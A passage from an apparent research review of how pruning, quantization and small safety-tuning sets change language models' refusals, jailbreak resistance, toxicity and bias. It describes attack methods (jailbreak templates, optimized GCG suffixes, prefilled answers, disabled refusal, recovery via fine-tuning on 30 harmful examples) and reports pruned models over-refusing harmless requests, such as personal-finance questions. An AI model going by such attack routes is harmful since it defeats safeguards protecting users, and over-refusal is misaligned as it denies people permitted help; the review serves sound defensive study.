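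On Mistral-7B, training with circuit breakers took 1,200 seconds and 36 gigabytes of GPU memory. Pruning needed half as much memory, 18 gigabytes, but was faster only with greedy search, which took 455 seconds. These figures come from Si and colleagues' dedicated comparison of time and memory use, and they differ somewhat from figures elsewhere in the paper.

### Whether the effect depends on these particular weights

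Orgad and colleagues pruned random weights to test whether zeroing almost any weights would disturb a model enough to spoil its harmful answers. They removed the same number from each matrix as in the targeted version and matched them in size. Neither harmfulness nor utility changed noticeably under any attack, so the number of weights removed can't explain the result.

In a stricter control, the researchers used the same importance score but left the top-ranked harmful weights in place and pruned a similar number from the next ranks. This reduced harmfulness, but by less than pruning the top-ranked weights did. The difference was small when the attacker only supplied the opening words and larger when refusal was also disabled. It was also larger in the Qwen models than in Llama. In Llama, however, pruning the next-ranked weights damaged instruction following more than pruning the top-ranked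 ones did.

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether their method could remove any ability they chose. They used it to find and prune the weights behind correct answers to 1,000 TriviaQA questions. As factual accuracy fell, the ability to write harmful answers fell roughly in proportion. Some of this asymmetry is expected, because harmful answers require factual recall but trivia answers don't require the ability to write harmful ones. The control shows that the method cannot isolate every ability, but not that harmfulness is a special case. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's work on sycophancy suggests that other narrow behaviours can also be separated from most benchmark performance.

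The weights behind different kinds of harm overlapped. Orgad and colleagues found weights using examples of one type of harm, pruned them, and tested the model on another type. They first removed examples that belonged to both types, such as a request for malware that steals personal data when the test type was privacy violation. Pruning on malware examples substantially reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content, and the effect transferred strongly between almost all pairs of types. The lists of weights for malware and physical harm also shared many entries, but had almost none in common with the list for trivia questions.

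This transfer matters because no calibration set covers every harmful request. It has been tested only across five broad categories of harm, all of which alignment training commonly teaches models to refuse. Harmful answers of kinds that developers rarely train against may not depend on the same weights.

The harmful weights were also spread through many layers. Orgad and colleagues could disable refusal by pruning only five to seven consecutive layers, or 11% to 16% of a model. To reduce harmful answers as much as pruning every layer did, they had to prune half of Llama's layers, and no half of either Qwen model was enough. Scoring only a few layers to save effort is therefore likely to give a weaker result.

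### Pruning heads and neurons against toxicity and bias

Other researchers have removed larger parts of models to reduce toxic or biased text. *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers* (2023) introduced a method that considers social bias when choosing which attention heads to prune. The method improved fairness, and the pruned models were as good at language modelling as models pruned for performance alone.

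The effect of switching off heads depends heavily on how researchers choose them. *CausalDetox* (2026) ranks heads by an estimate of how much they cause toxic output. Switching off the top 6 of the 1,024 heads in LLaMA-3-8B lowered toxicity by 6.9%, and switching off 36 lowered it by 16.4%, with little change in how well the model predicted ordinary text. Ranking heads with probes, small classifiers that detect toxicity from a head's activity, gave unstable results, and removing the top 12 increased toxicity by 3.1%. Probes can select heads that carry information about toxicity but don't help produce it.

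*Head Pursuit* (2025) supports the same point with a different intervention. Reversing the sign of the output of 8 to 32 selected heads in Mistral noticeably reduced toxic text, while reversing it for random heads left toxicity unchanged or raised it. These gains are modest given how many weights such interventions affect. Removing 36 heads from an 8-billion-weight Llama model disables roughly 36 million weights, about 450 times as many as Orgad and colleagues' method removes from a model of that size. The studies measured toxicity in ordinary text, so their percentages are not comparable with attack results.

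Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Bias*, compared pruning attention heads with pruning neurons. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct how much to offer a seller and varied only the seller's name. The model suggested lower prices for names associated with Black people, with a standardized difference of −0.59, where zero means equal treatment. They then pruned the heads or neurons that mattered more for those names than for names associated with white people.

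| Units pruned | Neurons | Attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| Found on the same product | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| Shared by nine other products | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Shared by services, activities and finance | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Pruning neurons worked better than pruning attention heads in each comparison, and at least 98% of the suggested prices stayed within the unpruned model's range. But the effect weakened as the calibration examples became less similar to the test, whereas pruning transferred strongly between types of harm. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model represents racial bias partly in ways specific to each context. Their procedure may have exaggerated the decline, because for the broader tests they pruned only neurons that appeared on every list and so removed fewer, whereas Orgad and colleagues pruned the full list from one harm type.

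Choosing which neurons to prune with an unsigned score can make bias worse. Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, looked for neurons that respond differently when a prompt mentions, for example, a Christian or a Muslim. They tested three models of 1 to 3 billion weights and zeroed at most 40 neurons. Llama-3.2-1B kept an average of 99.49% of its performance on general benchmarks. Removing five neurons lowered its religious bias score on ambiguous questions from 5.33% to 3.67%, but removing 40 raised it to 6.67%. The pruning score measured only how strongly a neuron responded, so it selected both neurons that promote a stereotype and neurons that suppress it. The signed score that Orgad and colleagues use avoids this problem.

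### What happens to ordinary abilities

Targeted pruning removes very little of a model but measurably reduces its other abilities. In Orgad and colleagues' tests, accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in the 14-billion-weight Qwen model. Average accuracy on a set of reasoning and language tasks fell from 63% to 58% in Llama and from 66% to 62% in Qwen. Across the full suite of 17 benchmarks, which included mathematics and programming, instruction following declined most. The researchers found that the pruned models became more cautious and tended to over-refuse, apparently because some of the removed weights normally suppress refusal.

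General benchmarks can miss this caution because they contain few requests that resemble harmful ones. Orgad and colleagues therefore wrote a set of harmless questions about personal finance, a subject in which models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. Llama refused 2.3% of these questions before pruning and 70.1% afterward. The pruned Qwen models refused only 1.4% and 0.5%, but they began apologizing before they answered. The 14-billion-weight model did so in 73.0% of its answers. The pruned Llama would be close to useless for answering financial questions, although its benchmark scores barely changed.

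Si and colleagues found similar side effects in a wider range of models. The Llama model in the table below had lost some of its safety during further training, and LLaVA accepts images as well as text.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal | Rated utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.17% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-7B, stored at 8 bits per weight | 20.7% → 3.83% | 21.0% → 41.0% | 8.13 → 7.13 |
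| Mistral-Nemo (12 billion weights) | 24.2% → 4.33% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small (23 billion) | 15.8% → 3.83% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |
| LLaVA, built on Mistral-7B | 17.1% → 1.96% | 17.0% → 26.3% | 7.88 → 6.45 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 8.00% → 0.67% | 40.2% → 43.0% | 7.40 → 6.97 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.67% → 1.00% | 42.5% → 65.0% | 7.35 → 6.48 |
| Llama-3-8B with weakened safety | 20.2% → 3.67% | 43.0% → 24.3% | 8.61 → 7.13 |

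Every model lost between 0.4 and 1.5 points of utility on a scale of 1 to 10, as rated by another language model. Si and colleagues call this loss minimal, which is generous. Over-refusal rose in seven of the eight cases and roughly doubled in Mistral-7B, which then refused nearly half of the harmless requests that looked suspicious. The exception was the weakened Llama model, which pruning made both safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

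The side effects also vary too much between models to predict one model's from another's. Even within the Mistral family, over-refusal rose by 23 percentage points in the 7-billion-weight model and by 8 points in the two larger ones.

### Recognising and explaining harm

A model that cannot write malware might still need to identify it, for instance when moderating messages. Orgad and colleagues tested whether pruning the weights behind harmful answers also damages a model's understanding of harm. They asked models whether a request was harmful, and separately asked them to explain why. Another language model graded the explanations from 1 to 5.

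At first the pruned models seemed to have lost both abilities, because they refused to discuss harmful requests at all. Llama refused every request for an explanation, up from 50%, and the 14-billion-weight Qwen model refused 99%, up from 1%. The Qwen model also refused 91% of the simple yes-or-no questions. To get past these refusals, the researchers supplied the first words of an answer, and most of the understanding reappeared:

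- Llama recognised practically all harmful requests before and after pruning, and the quality of its explanations fell only from 4.6 to 4.2. However, it labelled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%.
- Qwen recognised 90% of harmful requests, down from 99%, and labelled 8% of harmless ones as harmful, up from none. Its explanations fell from 5.0 to 3.9.

With the same kind of help, Llama's score for writing harmful answers fell from 0.55 to 0.04 and Qwen's from 0.17 to zero. Pruning therefore damaged the models' ability to write harmful answers far more than their ability to understand harm. The lists of weights behind the different abilities also had little in common, with a similarity below 0.033, where 1 means identical lists.

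This separation is easier to demonstrate in an experiment than to use. A moderation system built on one of these pruned models would have to supply the start of every answer, and one built on Llama would also raise many false alarms. Using an unpruned model for moderation is simpler.

### Alignment training and separable weights

Pruning reduces harmfulness with less damage to ordinary abilities in some models than in others. Orgad and colleagues measured this by pruning each model at many settings and recording the largest fall in harmfulness for a given loss of accuracy on TriviaQA. The table shows the largest fall for a loss of at most five percentage points. For both columns, the models were given AdvBench requests and the opening of a compliant answer. For the second column, the researchers had also disabled refusal, but only in models trained to follow instructions.

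| Model | Refusal intact | Refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained only | 47.5% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.2% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.3% | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 94.0% | 90.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 65.5% | 12.2% |
| Olmo 3 7B, pretrained only | 37.1% | – |
| Olmo 3 7B after supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B after DPO | 98.0% | 83.1% |
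| Olmo 3 7B after reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

The second column is the more demanding test of whether a model has lost the ability to produce harmful answers. Llama and the two Qwen models pass it comfortably, but Mistral, which lacks explicit alignment training, does not. Pruning removed only about half of Mistral's harmfulness, even with a loss of 20 percentage points of accuracy.

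Olmo is especially useful here because its developer published checkpoints from successive training stages. After supervised fine-tuning, pruning seemed to work well as long as the model could refuse, but most of the benefit disappeared when it couldn't. After DPO, most of the benefit remained even when the model couldn't refuse. Orgad and colleagues suggest that alignment first trains a model to refuse and later concentrates critical parts of its harmful ability in a small, separable set of weights.

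The evidence for that explanation is suggestive but not conclusive. The DPO checkpoint has also had more training than the one before it, and nobody has trained otherwise identical models with and without preference examples. Qwen's pretrained models complicate the explanation, because the 14-billion-weight version allowed a 93.5% reduction with refusal intact before any instruction training. It already refused or added warnings in 48% of cases, which suggests that its pretraining text contained examples of safe behaviour.

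Model size also seems to matter. Among Qwen2.5 models, Orgad and colleagues found no useful separation between harmful and other abilities at 1.5 billion weights. At 7 billion, the separation came with losses in other abilities, and it was clearest at 14 and 32 billion. These results come from one model family and from attacks that left refusal intact, so the trend may not extend to models with a trillion weights. With refusal disabled, the 32-billion-weight model kept much more harmful ability on the HEx-PHI requests than the 14-billion-weight one.

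### Whether the gain on Mistral is mostly added refusal

The two studies appear to disagree about Mistral-7B. Si and colleagues nearly eliminated its unsafe answers, while Orgad and colleagues could not separate its harmful weights from the rest once they had disabled refusal. Both results would make sense if Si and colleagues' method worked by making the model refuse more often.

In Si and colleagues' tests, pruning raised the share of HarmBench requests that Mistral-7B refused from 55.7% to 93.2%. This increase of 37.5 percentage points could more than account for the 21.6-point fall in unsafe answers. Over-refusal also doubled. Orgad and colleagues saw the same pattern in a slightly newer version of the model. With refusal intact, pruning reduced harmfulness by 65.5%, and the share of answers with refusals or warnings rose from 40% to 83%. When refusal was disabled, pruning reduced harmfulness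 by only 12.2%.

Some evidence suggests that pruning does more than increase refusal. Si and colleagues examined token probabilities and found that pruning made the first token of an unsafe answer less likely and refusal phrases more likely, as added refusal would. But it also lowered the probability of some dangerous details later in the answer, such as the name of an explosive. Their method removes far more weights than Orgad and colleagues' does, so it could plausibly damage more of the harmful ability itself. In the weakened Llama model, unsafe answers and over-refusal both fell after pruning, so a general increase in caution can't fully explain that result.

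Most of the gain on Mistral still most likely comes from added refusal. Testing the pruned models with refusal disabled would settle this, but Si and colleagues did not do so. The answer matters most to people who release model weights, because anyone who has the weights can write the start of the model's answer or remove the refusal. It matters less to a company whose users can only send prompts. For that company, the roughly 60% to 99% reductions in attack success on Mistral-7B are valuable even if they come entirely from refusals, provided its users can tolerate more refusals of harmless requests.

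### Harmful fine-tuning after pruning

Pruned models can learn to give harmful answers again. Orgad and colleagues largely restored these answers by fine-tuning their pruned models on just 30 harmful examples, because most of the knowledge needed for the answers had stayed in the model. The pruned weights were necessary for producing harmful answers, but most of the process depended on other weights. When the researchers kept only the weights they had marked for pruning and zeroed the rest, the model stopped working.

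The recovery was incomplete in some cases. After the same fine-tuning, the models were given the start of each answer and completed it. Another language model then rated each answer from 1 to 10 for how useful it would be to a malicious user. The median for unpruned models was 9. Pruned models received more scores between 1 and 4, often because they copied the form of a harmful answer without its substance. Asked to develop a tool that writes fake business reviews, the unpruned Llama described its features in detail, while the pruned one gave only a name and a one-sentence description. StrongREJECT scored these answers 0.95 and 0.81, which reflects only a small part of the difference between them.

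Making an attacker do a little extra work is weak protection when the fine-tuning takes only 30 examples. Orgad and colleagues describe their results as "insight rather than a deployable defense". They write that the method would need tests on larger models, a fix for the damage to neighbouring harmless topics, and a way to fit into existing alignment training before anyone could rely on it.

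## Whether pruning for compression makes a model safer

Pruning for compression selects weights without regard to harmful answers. *Pruning for Protection* (Hasan, Rugina and Wang, 2024) reported that it can still make a model harder to jailbreak, but the gain was small and appeared only under light pruning. Later tests at the sparsity that compression usually aims for mostly found a loss of safety.

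### The gain from light pruning

Hasan and colleagues wrote 225 harmful tasks, 45 in each of five categories such as misinformation, cybercrime and hate speech. They inserted each task into ten jailbreak templates to make 2,250 prompts. Some templates used role-play, while others used a disguised task or a claim of special privileges. The researchers tested LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2, each with 7 billion weights. They used Wanda to prune 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights in the attention matrices and left the feed-forward matrices alone. Attention holds about a third of the layer weights in LLaMA-2 7B, so pruning 20% of the attention weights removes only about 7% of the layer weights.

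A fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted the answers into refusals, incomplete answers and correct answers, and only refusals counted as safe. An answer in which a pruned model tried to help with a harmful task but failed therefore did not count as safe.

Pruning raised LLaMA-2 Chat's refusal rate by an average of 8.5% across the five categories. Resistance peaked at 20% sparsity, declined at 30%, and eventually fell below that of the unpruned model. Vicuna improved moderately and Mistral hardly at all.

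Hasan and colleagues concluded that the benefit depends on how safe a model is before pruning, since LLaMA-2 Chat had the most safety training and Mistral was the least safe. A simpler possibility is that pruning changed Mistral too little to affect its refusals in either direction. At 30% sparsity, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 6.943 to 7.259 in LLaMA-2 and from 6.902 to 7.163 in Vicuna, but only from 5.938 to 5.944 in Mistral.

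The researchers think pruning acts as a regularizer, making a model rely less on peculiarities of its training data. In pruned LLaMA-2 models, the tokens of the harmful task attended more to one another and less to the surrounding template, and this effect also peaked at 20%. The pruned model also assigned the templates a lower probability. In a separate experiment with linear regression, Wanda often reduced the error on new data, though usually only slightly (from 1.48 to 1.45 in one setting). These observations fit the explanation, but a match between two curves over a few sparsity levels can't establish the cause.

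### How strong the evidence is

The 2,250 prompts are the best evidence for the claim, but they share only ten templates. If one template went from always working to never working, the refusal rate would rise by ten percentage points, which is more than the average gain. Hasan and colleagues also chose to prune attention because it gave better safety results than pruning the feed-forward matrices or all matrices, so the reported gain is somewhat optimistic. They did not report over-refusal, so the pruned models may also refuse harmless requests more often.

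When the researchers put requests from AdvBench into their templates, the gain almost disappeared. LLaMA-2 Chat refused 5,699 of 5,720 prompts before pruning, 5,706 at 20% sparsity and 5,695 at 30%. The unpruned model already refused 99.6% of these prompts, so there was little room for improvement.

The evidence on automated attacks is weaker still. The researchers used GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a request. Because the search is expensive, they ran it on only ten requests for each version of the model:

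| Attention sparsity | Successful attacks out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4 |
| 10% | 5 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 30% | 0 |
| 40% | 4 |

Hasan and colleagues reported a p value of 0.03 for the result at 30%. The p value is the probability of a difference at least this large if pruning has no effect. Their figure matches a normal approximation, which is unreliable with ten attacks per group. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by counting the possible outcomes. If four of twenty attacks succeed and pruning makes no difference, the probability that all four hit the unpruned model is

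C(10, 4) / C(20, 4) = 210 / 4,845 ≈ 0.043

The opposite result is equally likely, so the two-sided p value is about 0.09. The researchers also tried four sparsity levels, which made a striking result more likely to occur by chance. Multiplying by four, the usual simple correction, raises the p value to about 0.35. Successes also returned to four at 40%, which is another reason to treat the zero as a fluke.

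Hasan and colleagues found no significant loss of performance overall from pruning, but LLaMA-2's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell from 19.71% to 18.20% at 20% sparsity and to 15.47% at 30%, more than a fifth below its original score. Pruning to 30% looked best against GCG, but it gave the lowest mathematics score and also reduced resistance to the handwritten templates.

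Pruning plausibly makes LLaMA-2 Chat slightly safer against these ten templates, but the study gives little reason to expect the same gain with other models or attacks.

### Toxicity scores and broken text

Some apparent safety gains come from models that can no longer write properly. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested four pruning methods at 10% to 60% sparsity on LLaMA-2 and on Tülu-2, a version of LLaMA-2 trained to follow instructions. They tested both models at 7 and 13 billion weights. In one group of tests, the models responded to provocative prompts and classifiers rated the text they wrote. In another, the models chose between fixed answers to questions that invite a stereotype.

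The two kinds of test disagreed. As pruning became heavier, the classifiers flagged less text as toxic or disrespectful, because they tend to rate broken English as harmless. This was clearest with magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights regardless of their inputs. Its toxicity scores fell close to zero once the output was no longer language.

In the multiple-choice tests, a model damaged by pruning still has to pick an answer, so it cannot look harmless by writing nonsense. On these tests, bias stayed about the same or grew under every method except magnitude pruning, while accuracy fell. The effects of increasing sparsity also varied across social groups, with no clear pattern, so a stable average can hide worse treatment of a particular group.

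A model's toxicity score can rise and then fall as pruning gets heavier. In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025) report that Llama-2-7B-chat's score was about 0.0075 before pruning, peaked at 0.044 with 20% of the channels removed, and declined under heavier pruning. Testing only the most heavily pruned version would have missed the peak. The researchers warn that the decline may reflect flatter, less coherent text.

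These results don't directly contradict Hasan and colleagues, who measured refusals and counted failed attempts as unsafe. But the results mean that lower toxicity after compression isn't evidence of safety until someone has read the answers.

### Refusal when half the weights are gone

Compression often removes about half of a model's weights, far more than Hasan and colleagues removed. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) tested two Llama models pruned this heavily on 100 AdvBench requests. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested two text models on 100 AdvBench requests and six vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on two other benchmarks. The table gives attack success before and after half the weights were removed with Wanda. In the vision-language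 models, only the language part was pruned.

| Model and test | Unpruned | 50% sparsity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, plain requests | 16% | 17% | Chhabra and Khalili |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, optimized suffix | 9% | 24% | Chhabra and Khalili |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, plain requests | 1% | 4% | Chhabra and Khalili |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, optimized suffix | 1% | 13% | Chhabra and Khalili |
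| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, plain requests | 4% | 23% | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, plain requests | 0% | 6% | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.9% | 14.5% | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.8% | 22.2% | Li and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 2.7% | 9.0% | Li and colleagues |
| LLaVA-NeXT on Llama 3 | 12.9% | 17.7% | Li and colleagues |
| LLaVA-NeXT on Mistral | 14.7% | 17.6% | Li and colleagues |
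| LLaVA-NeXT on Vicuna | 15.3% | 18.1% | Li and colleagues |

Attack success rose in every row, so no model became safer. Some of the increases amount to only a few answers, because each request in the AdvBench tests counts for one percentage point. A team that checked only accuracy could easily overlook the loss of safety. Llama-3.1's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was 82.17% both before and after pruning, while its attack success rose from 4% to 23%.

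Chhabra and Khalili counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack, so nonsense made a model look more dangerous. This may explain part of their most extreme result, a rise in attack success from 16% to 60% when magnitude pruning removed half of Llama-2's weights. Li and colleagues used a safety classifier, which is more likely to label nonsense as safe. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) avoided both errors by separating genuine refusals from incoherent failures and harmful answers. They found that genuine refusals dropped sharply between 30% and 50% Wanda sparsity.

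The damage also depends on the pruning method. When Li and colleagues removed half the weights of Qwen2.5-VL, the attack success rate rose from 1.9% to 14.5% with Wanda but only to 3.1% with SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights. The average score on ordinary tasks was 88.6% with Wanda and 87.3% with SparseGPT. This comparison covers only one model, but if others behave the same way, SparseGPT would be the safer choice and only slightly worse at ordinary tasks.

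Removing whole layers seems especially harmful to refusal. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. The models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe requests before pruning and 29% to 51% afterward. They also lost nearly all their ability to do mathematics and call software functions. The researchers didn't check whether the responses that weren't refusals were harmful, so some may have been useless.

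Models pruned this heavily need further training, and the training examples then affect refusal as much as the pruning does. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe requests and 51% of harmless ones. After retraining on a mixture that included safety examples, the pruned model was again overcautious and refused 59% of harmless requests. When retrained without them, it refused only 6% of harmless requests but also only 50% of unsafe ones.

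### Why quantization does less harm

Chhabra and Khalili compared pruning with quantization by looking at the refusal direction, which is a model's average internal activations on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. Erasing this direction from the activations makes an aligned model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

The quantized and pruned models each still had a single refusal direction. Quantization to 8 or 4 bits left it almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to the original (1 means identical directions). After pruning, the similarity ranged from 0.34 to 0.90. Chhabra and Khalili argue that this shift explains why pruned models are less safe.

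The paper's own measurements only partly support the argument. In two pruned versions of Llama-2, the direction's similarity to the original was 0.35 and 0.54. The optimized suffixes succeeded 13% of the time against the first version and 24% against the second, so the model whose direction had moved further resisted them better. The size of the shift is therefore a poor substitute for testing refusals.

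Other evidence also indicates that quantization does less damage than pruning. Xu and colleagues found that it left bias, toxicity and performance mostly unchanged at compression rates where pruning had done clear damage. *SafeStart* (2026) cites work in which quantizing the weights was close to neutral for most models. The evidence that Cui and colleagues cite for weaker jailbreak resistance after quantization may therefore apply only to particular models or settings. *SafeStart* deals with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks, and cites evidence that compressing these models also weakens their safety.

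### Pruning that protects refusal

Compression calibrated on general text may remove weights that matter mainly for refusal. The simplest remedy is to include refusals in the calibration data. Chhabra and Khalili calibrated Wanda on harmful AdvBench requests that Llama-2 had declined. Compared with calibration on Alpaca, this lowered the success rate of attacks with optimized suffixes from 24% to 13% in Llama-2 and from 13% to 4% in Llama-3. It also lowered the average score on five ordinary tasks by 1.7 percentage points in Llama-2 and 0.3 points in Llama-3. The test requests came from the same collection as the calibration data, so the benefit for unfamiliar requests is probably smaller.

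Patel and colleagues protect refusal only when a request looks harmful. They modified dynamic pruning, which decides for each batch of inputs which channels (the inputs to a weight matrix) to skip. Their program first runs a small part of the input through a few layers and compares the resulting activity with stored records from harmful and harmless prompts. If it is closer to the harmful record, the program keeps the channels that are most active on harmful prompts and prunes only among the rest. The formula in the paper reverses this comparison and would trigger on inputs that resemble the harmless record, so anyone implementing the method should follow the description instead.

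With 30% of its channels pruned, Llama-2-7B-chat with protection refused 57% of prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak attempts. It refused 38% with unmodified dynamic pruning and 32% when channels were chosen at random. Protection did not fully restore the original behavior. In the paper's results table, the rate of wrongly accepted prompts was 25.4% with protection, 31.3% without it, and zero by definition for the unpruned model. The paper's text gives the first two rates as 21.6% and 35.3%.

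Targeted pruning removes weights that are active when a model produces harmful answers, while Patel and colleagues' rule protects weights that are active on harmful prompts. The two need not conflict, because an aligned model usually refuses harmful prompts, so much of its activity on them supports refusal. In a model that usually complies, the rule could protect the weights behind harmful answers.

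### Pruning that limits bias

Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026), in *Debias-SparseGPT*, adapted SparseGPT to limit the bias that pruning adds. They calibrated it on pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "Women don't know how to drive" and the same sentence about men. If X₀ and X₁ are a matrix's inputs for the two sentences and ΔX is their difference, the method looks for pruned weights W′ that minimize

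½‖(W − W′)X₀‖² + ½‖(W − W′)X₁‖² + ‖(W − W′)ΔX‖²

The first two terms keep the output for each sentence close to the unpruned model's output. The third keeps the difference between the two outputs close to what it was before pruning, so that pruning doesn't widen the gap between groups. The method is therefore designed to preserve the unpruned model's behaviour, including any bias it already has.

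The researchers measured bias with UnQover, whose questions cannot be answered from the given text. The score is the percentage of questions for which a model correctly chooses "not stated", and random guessing would score 33%.

| Model and weights removed | Unpruned | SparseGPT | Debias-SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, one in every four | 30.1 | 35.6 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 25% unstructured | 30.1 | 27.3 | 34.9 |
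| Llama-3.1-8B, 50% unstructured | 30.1 | 27.4 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one in every four | 73.2 | 70.6 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 50% unstructured | 73.2 | 78.4 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, two in every four | 73.2 | 28.5 | 24.9 |
| The same, with 256 conversations added to the calibration data | 73.2 | 42.5 | 47.3 |

The paper's most striking result, Llama's jump to 60.5, is hard to attribute to the method. A procedure designed to preserve behaviour is unlikely to double the original score, and removing the same share of weights without a fixed pattern gave only 34.9. Proskurina and colleagues suggest that Llama changed so much because its original answers had low confidence. In the other eight models, with one weight in every four removed, Debias-SparseGPT beat SparseGPT by 0.2 to 5.2 points. On BBQ, another test of stereotyped answers, it did better in five of the nine models and worse in four.

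Ordinary compression could increase or reduce bias. SparseGPT improved Qwen's score when it could remove any half of the weights, but lowered the score to below chance when it had to remove two weights from every group of four. Adding varied conversations to the calibration data recovered more of that loss than switching to the debiasing method did.

Models pruned with Debias-SparseGPT also gave fewer unsafe answers on HarmBench than those pruned with SparseGPT (19.0% against 26.5% for Llama, and 2.5% against 5.5% for Qwen). Proskurina and colleagues did not report rates for the unpruned models, so we can't tell from these figures whether either method made the models safer.

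### Restoring removed weights

A team that has already pruned a model can put some of the missing weights back if it still has the original. Li and colleagues do this in two steps, which they call Hierarchical Safety Realignment:

1. Switch off each attention head of the original model in turn and measure how much its internal response to harmful requests changes. Keep the few heads with the largest effect.
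2. Within those heads, score every weight on refusals and on ordinary answers. Restore a removed weight if it ranks high for refusals and is also reasonably useful for ordinary answers.

The second condition prevents the repair from restoring weights that would damage utility. The procedure restored fewer than 2 of every 10,000 removed weights, so the model stayed almost as sparse as before.

In the six vision-language models, it recovered between 15% and 104% of the safety lost to Wanda pruning. The highest figure came from LLaVA-NeXT on Mistral, which had lost only 2.9 percentage points, so a small gain was enough to produce it. In Qwen2-VL, attack success fell from 22.2% to 16.8%, still well above the original 6.8%. The text models improved less. Attack success fell from 23% to 19% in Llama-3.1 and from 6% to 4% in Qwen2.5, or four and two fewer harmful answers out of 100.

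Chhabra and Khalili's repair strengthens the original refusal direction r instead. In the layer where that direction was found, they change each matrix W that writes into the token's vector:

W′ = W + α r rᵀW

This amplifies the part of the matrix's output along r, with α set to 0.01 or 0.02. After pruning calibrated on Alpaca, the repair lowered the success rate of attacks with optimized suffixes by 41% in Llama-2 and 17% in Llama-3. These are relative reductions, so Llama-3's rate fell only from 13% to about 11%. Scores on ordinary tasks changed by at most two percentage points. The repair replaces zeros with nonzero values throughout the altered matrices, so that layer loses some of its compression.

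Both repairs need few resources, but neither reliably restores a model's original level of safety. A team that can use a slightly larger model may do better by pruning less. In Qwen2-VL, pruning to 40% sparsity gave an attack success rate of 10.7%, lower than the 16.8% that Li and colleagues reached by repairing the 50% version. The 40% version also preserved more utility.

### When to expect a gain, a loss or no change

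A safety gain is most plausible when a team removes 10% to 20% of the attention weights from a model with strong refusal training. Even then, the gain is likely to be small, and the direct evidence comes from models released in 2023. Such light, scattered pruning also saves no memory or time by itself, so the uncertain safety benefit would be the only reason to do it.

**Little change** is the best guess for quantization to 8 or 4 bits, although exceptions are common enough to justify a test.

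Pruning is likely to make a model less safe when a team removes about half the weights, and even more likely to when it removes whole layers. The size of the effect is hard to predict. With the same method and sparsity, the attack success rate rose by about 3 percentage points in some models and by 19 in Llama-3.1. Including refusals in the calibration data and using a method that adjusts the remaining weights may reduce the harm to safety. Pruning can increase or decrease social bias, so a team needs to measure it separately.

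All of these tests used models with at most 14 billion weights. Compression often reduces larger models' scores on ordinary benchmarks less, but it is unknown whether it also affects their refusals less.

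## Training on a small set of safety examples

Mixing a few hundred harmful requests, each paired with a safe answer, into ordinary training data often sharply reduces a model's harmful answers. But badly chosen pairs can make a model less safe, and in models that reason step by step, the training can remove much of their skill in mathematics and science.

### Writing the requests and answers

For *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) drew 2,000 questions at random from Anthropic's red-teaming dataset, a record of people trying to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write new answers because the chatbot's original replies varied widely in safety and often contained no refusal. Most of the new answers were refusals with a short reason, and the researchers reviewed them by hand.

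Evasive answers don't work as well as refusals. MPT-7b-chat, an open model whose training data included another Anthropic dataset, often responded to harmful requests with a prompt to rephrase. Its responses to malicious instructions averaged 1.65 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.22 for a LLaMA model trained with 500 of the new examples.

Bianchi and colleagues added their safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions and answers from Alpaca, so that the model trained on far more helpful answers than refusals.

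### From 100 to 2,000 safety examples

Bianchi and colleagues trained LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion weights, and Falcon 7B. All three had only been pretrained, so they learned to follow instructions and to refuse in the same run. The researchers trained one version of each model without safety examples and the others with 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000. They used rank-4 LoRA, applied only to the query and value matrices in the LLaMA models, and trained for four epochs on two GPUs. Each batch held 128 examples, including about three safety examples when the training set contained 500.

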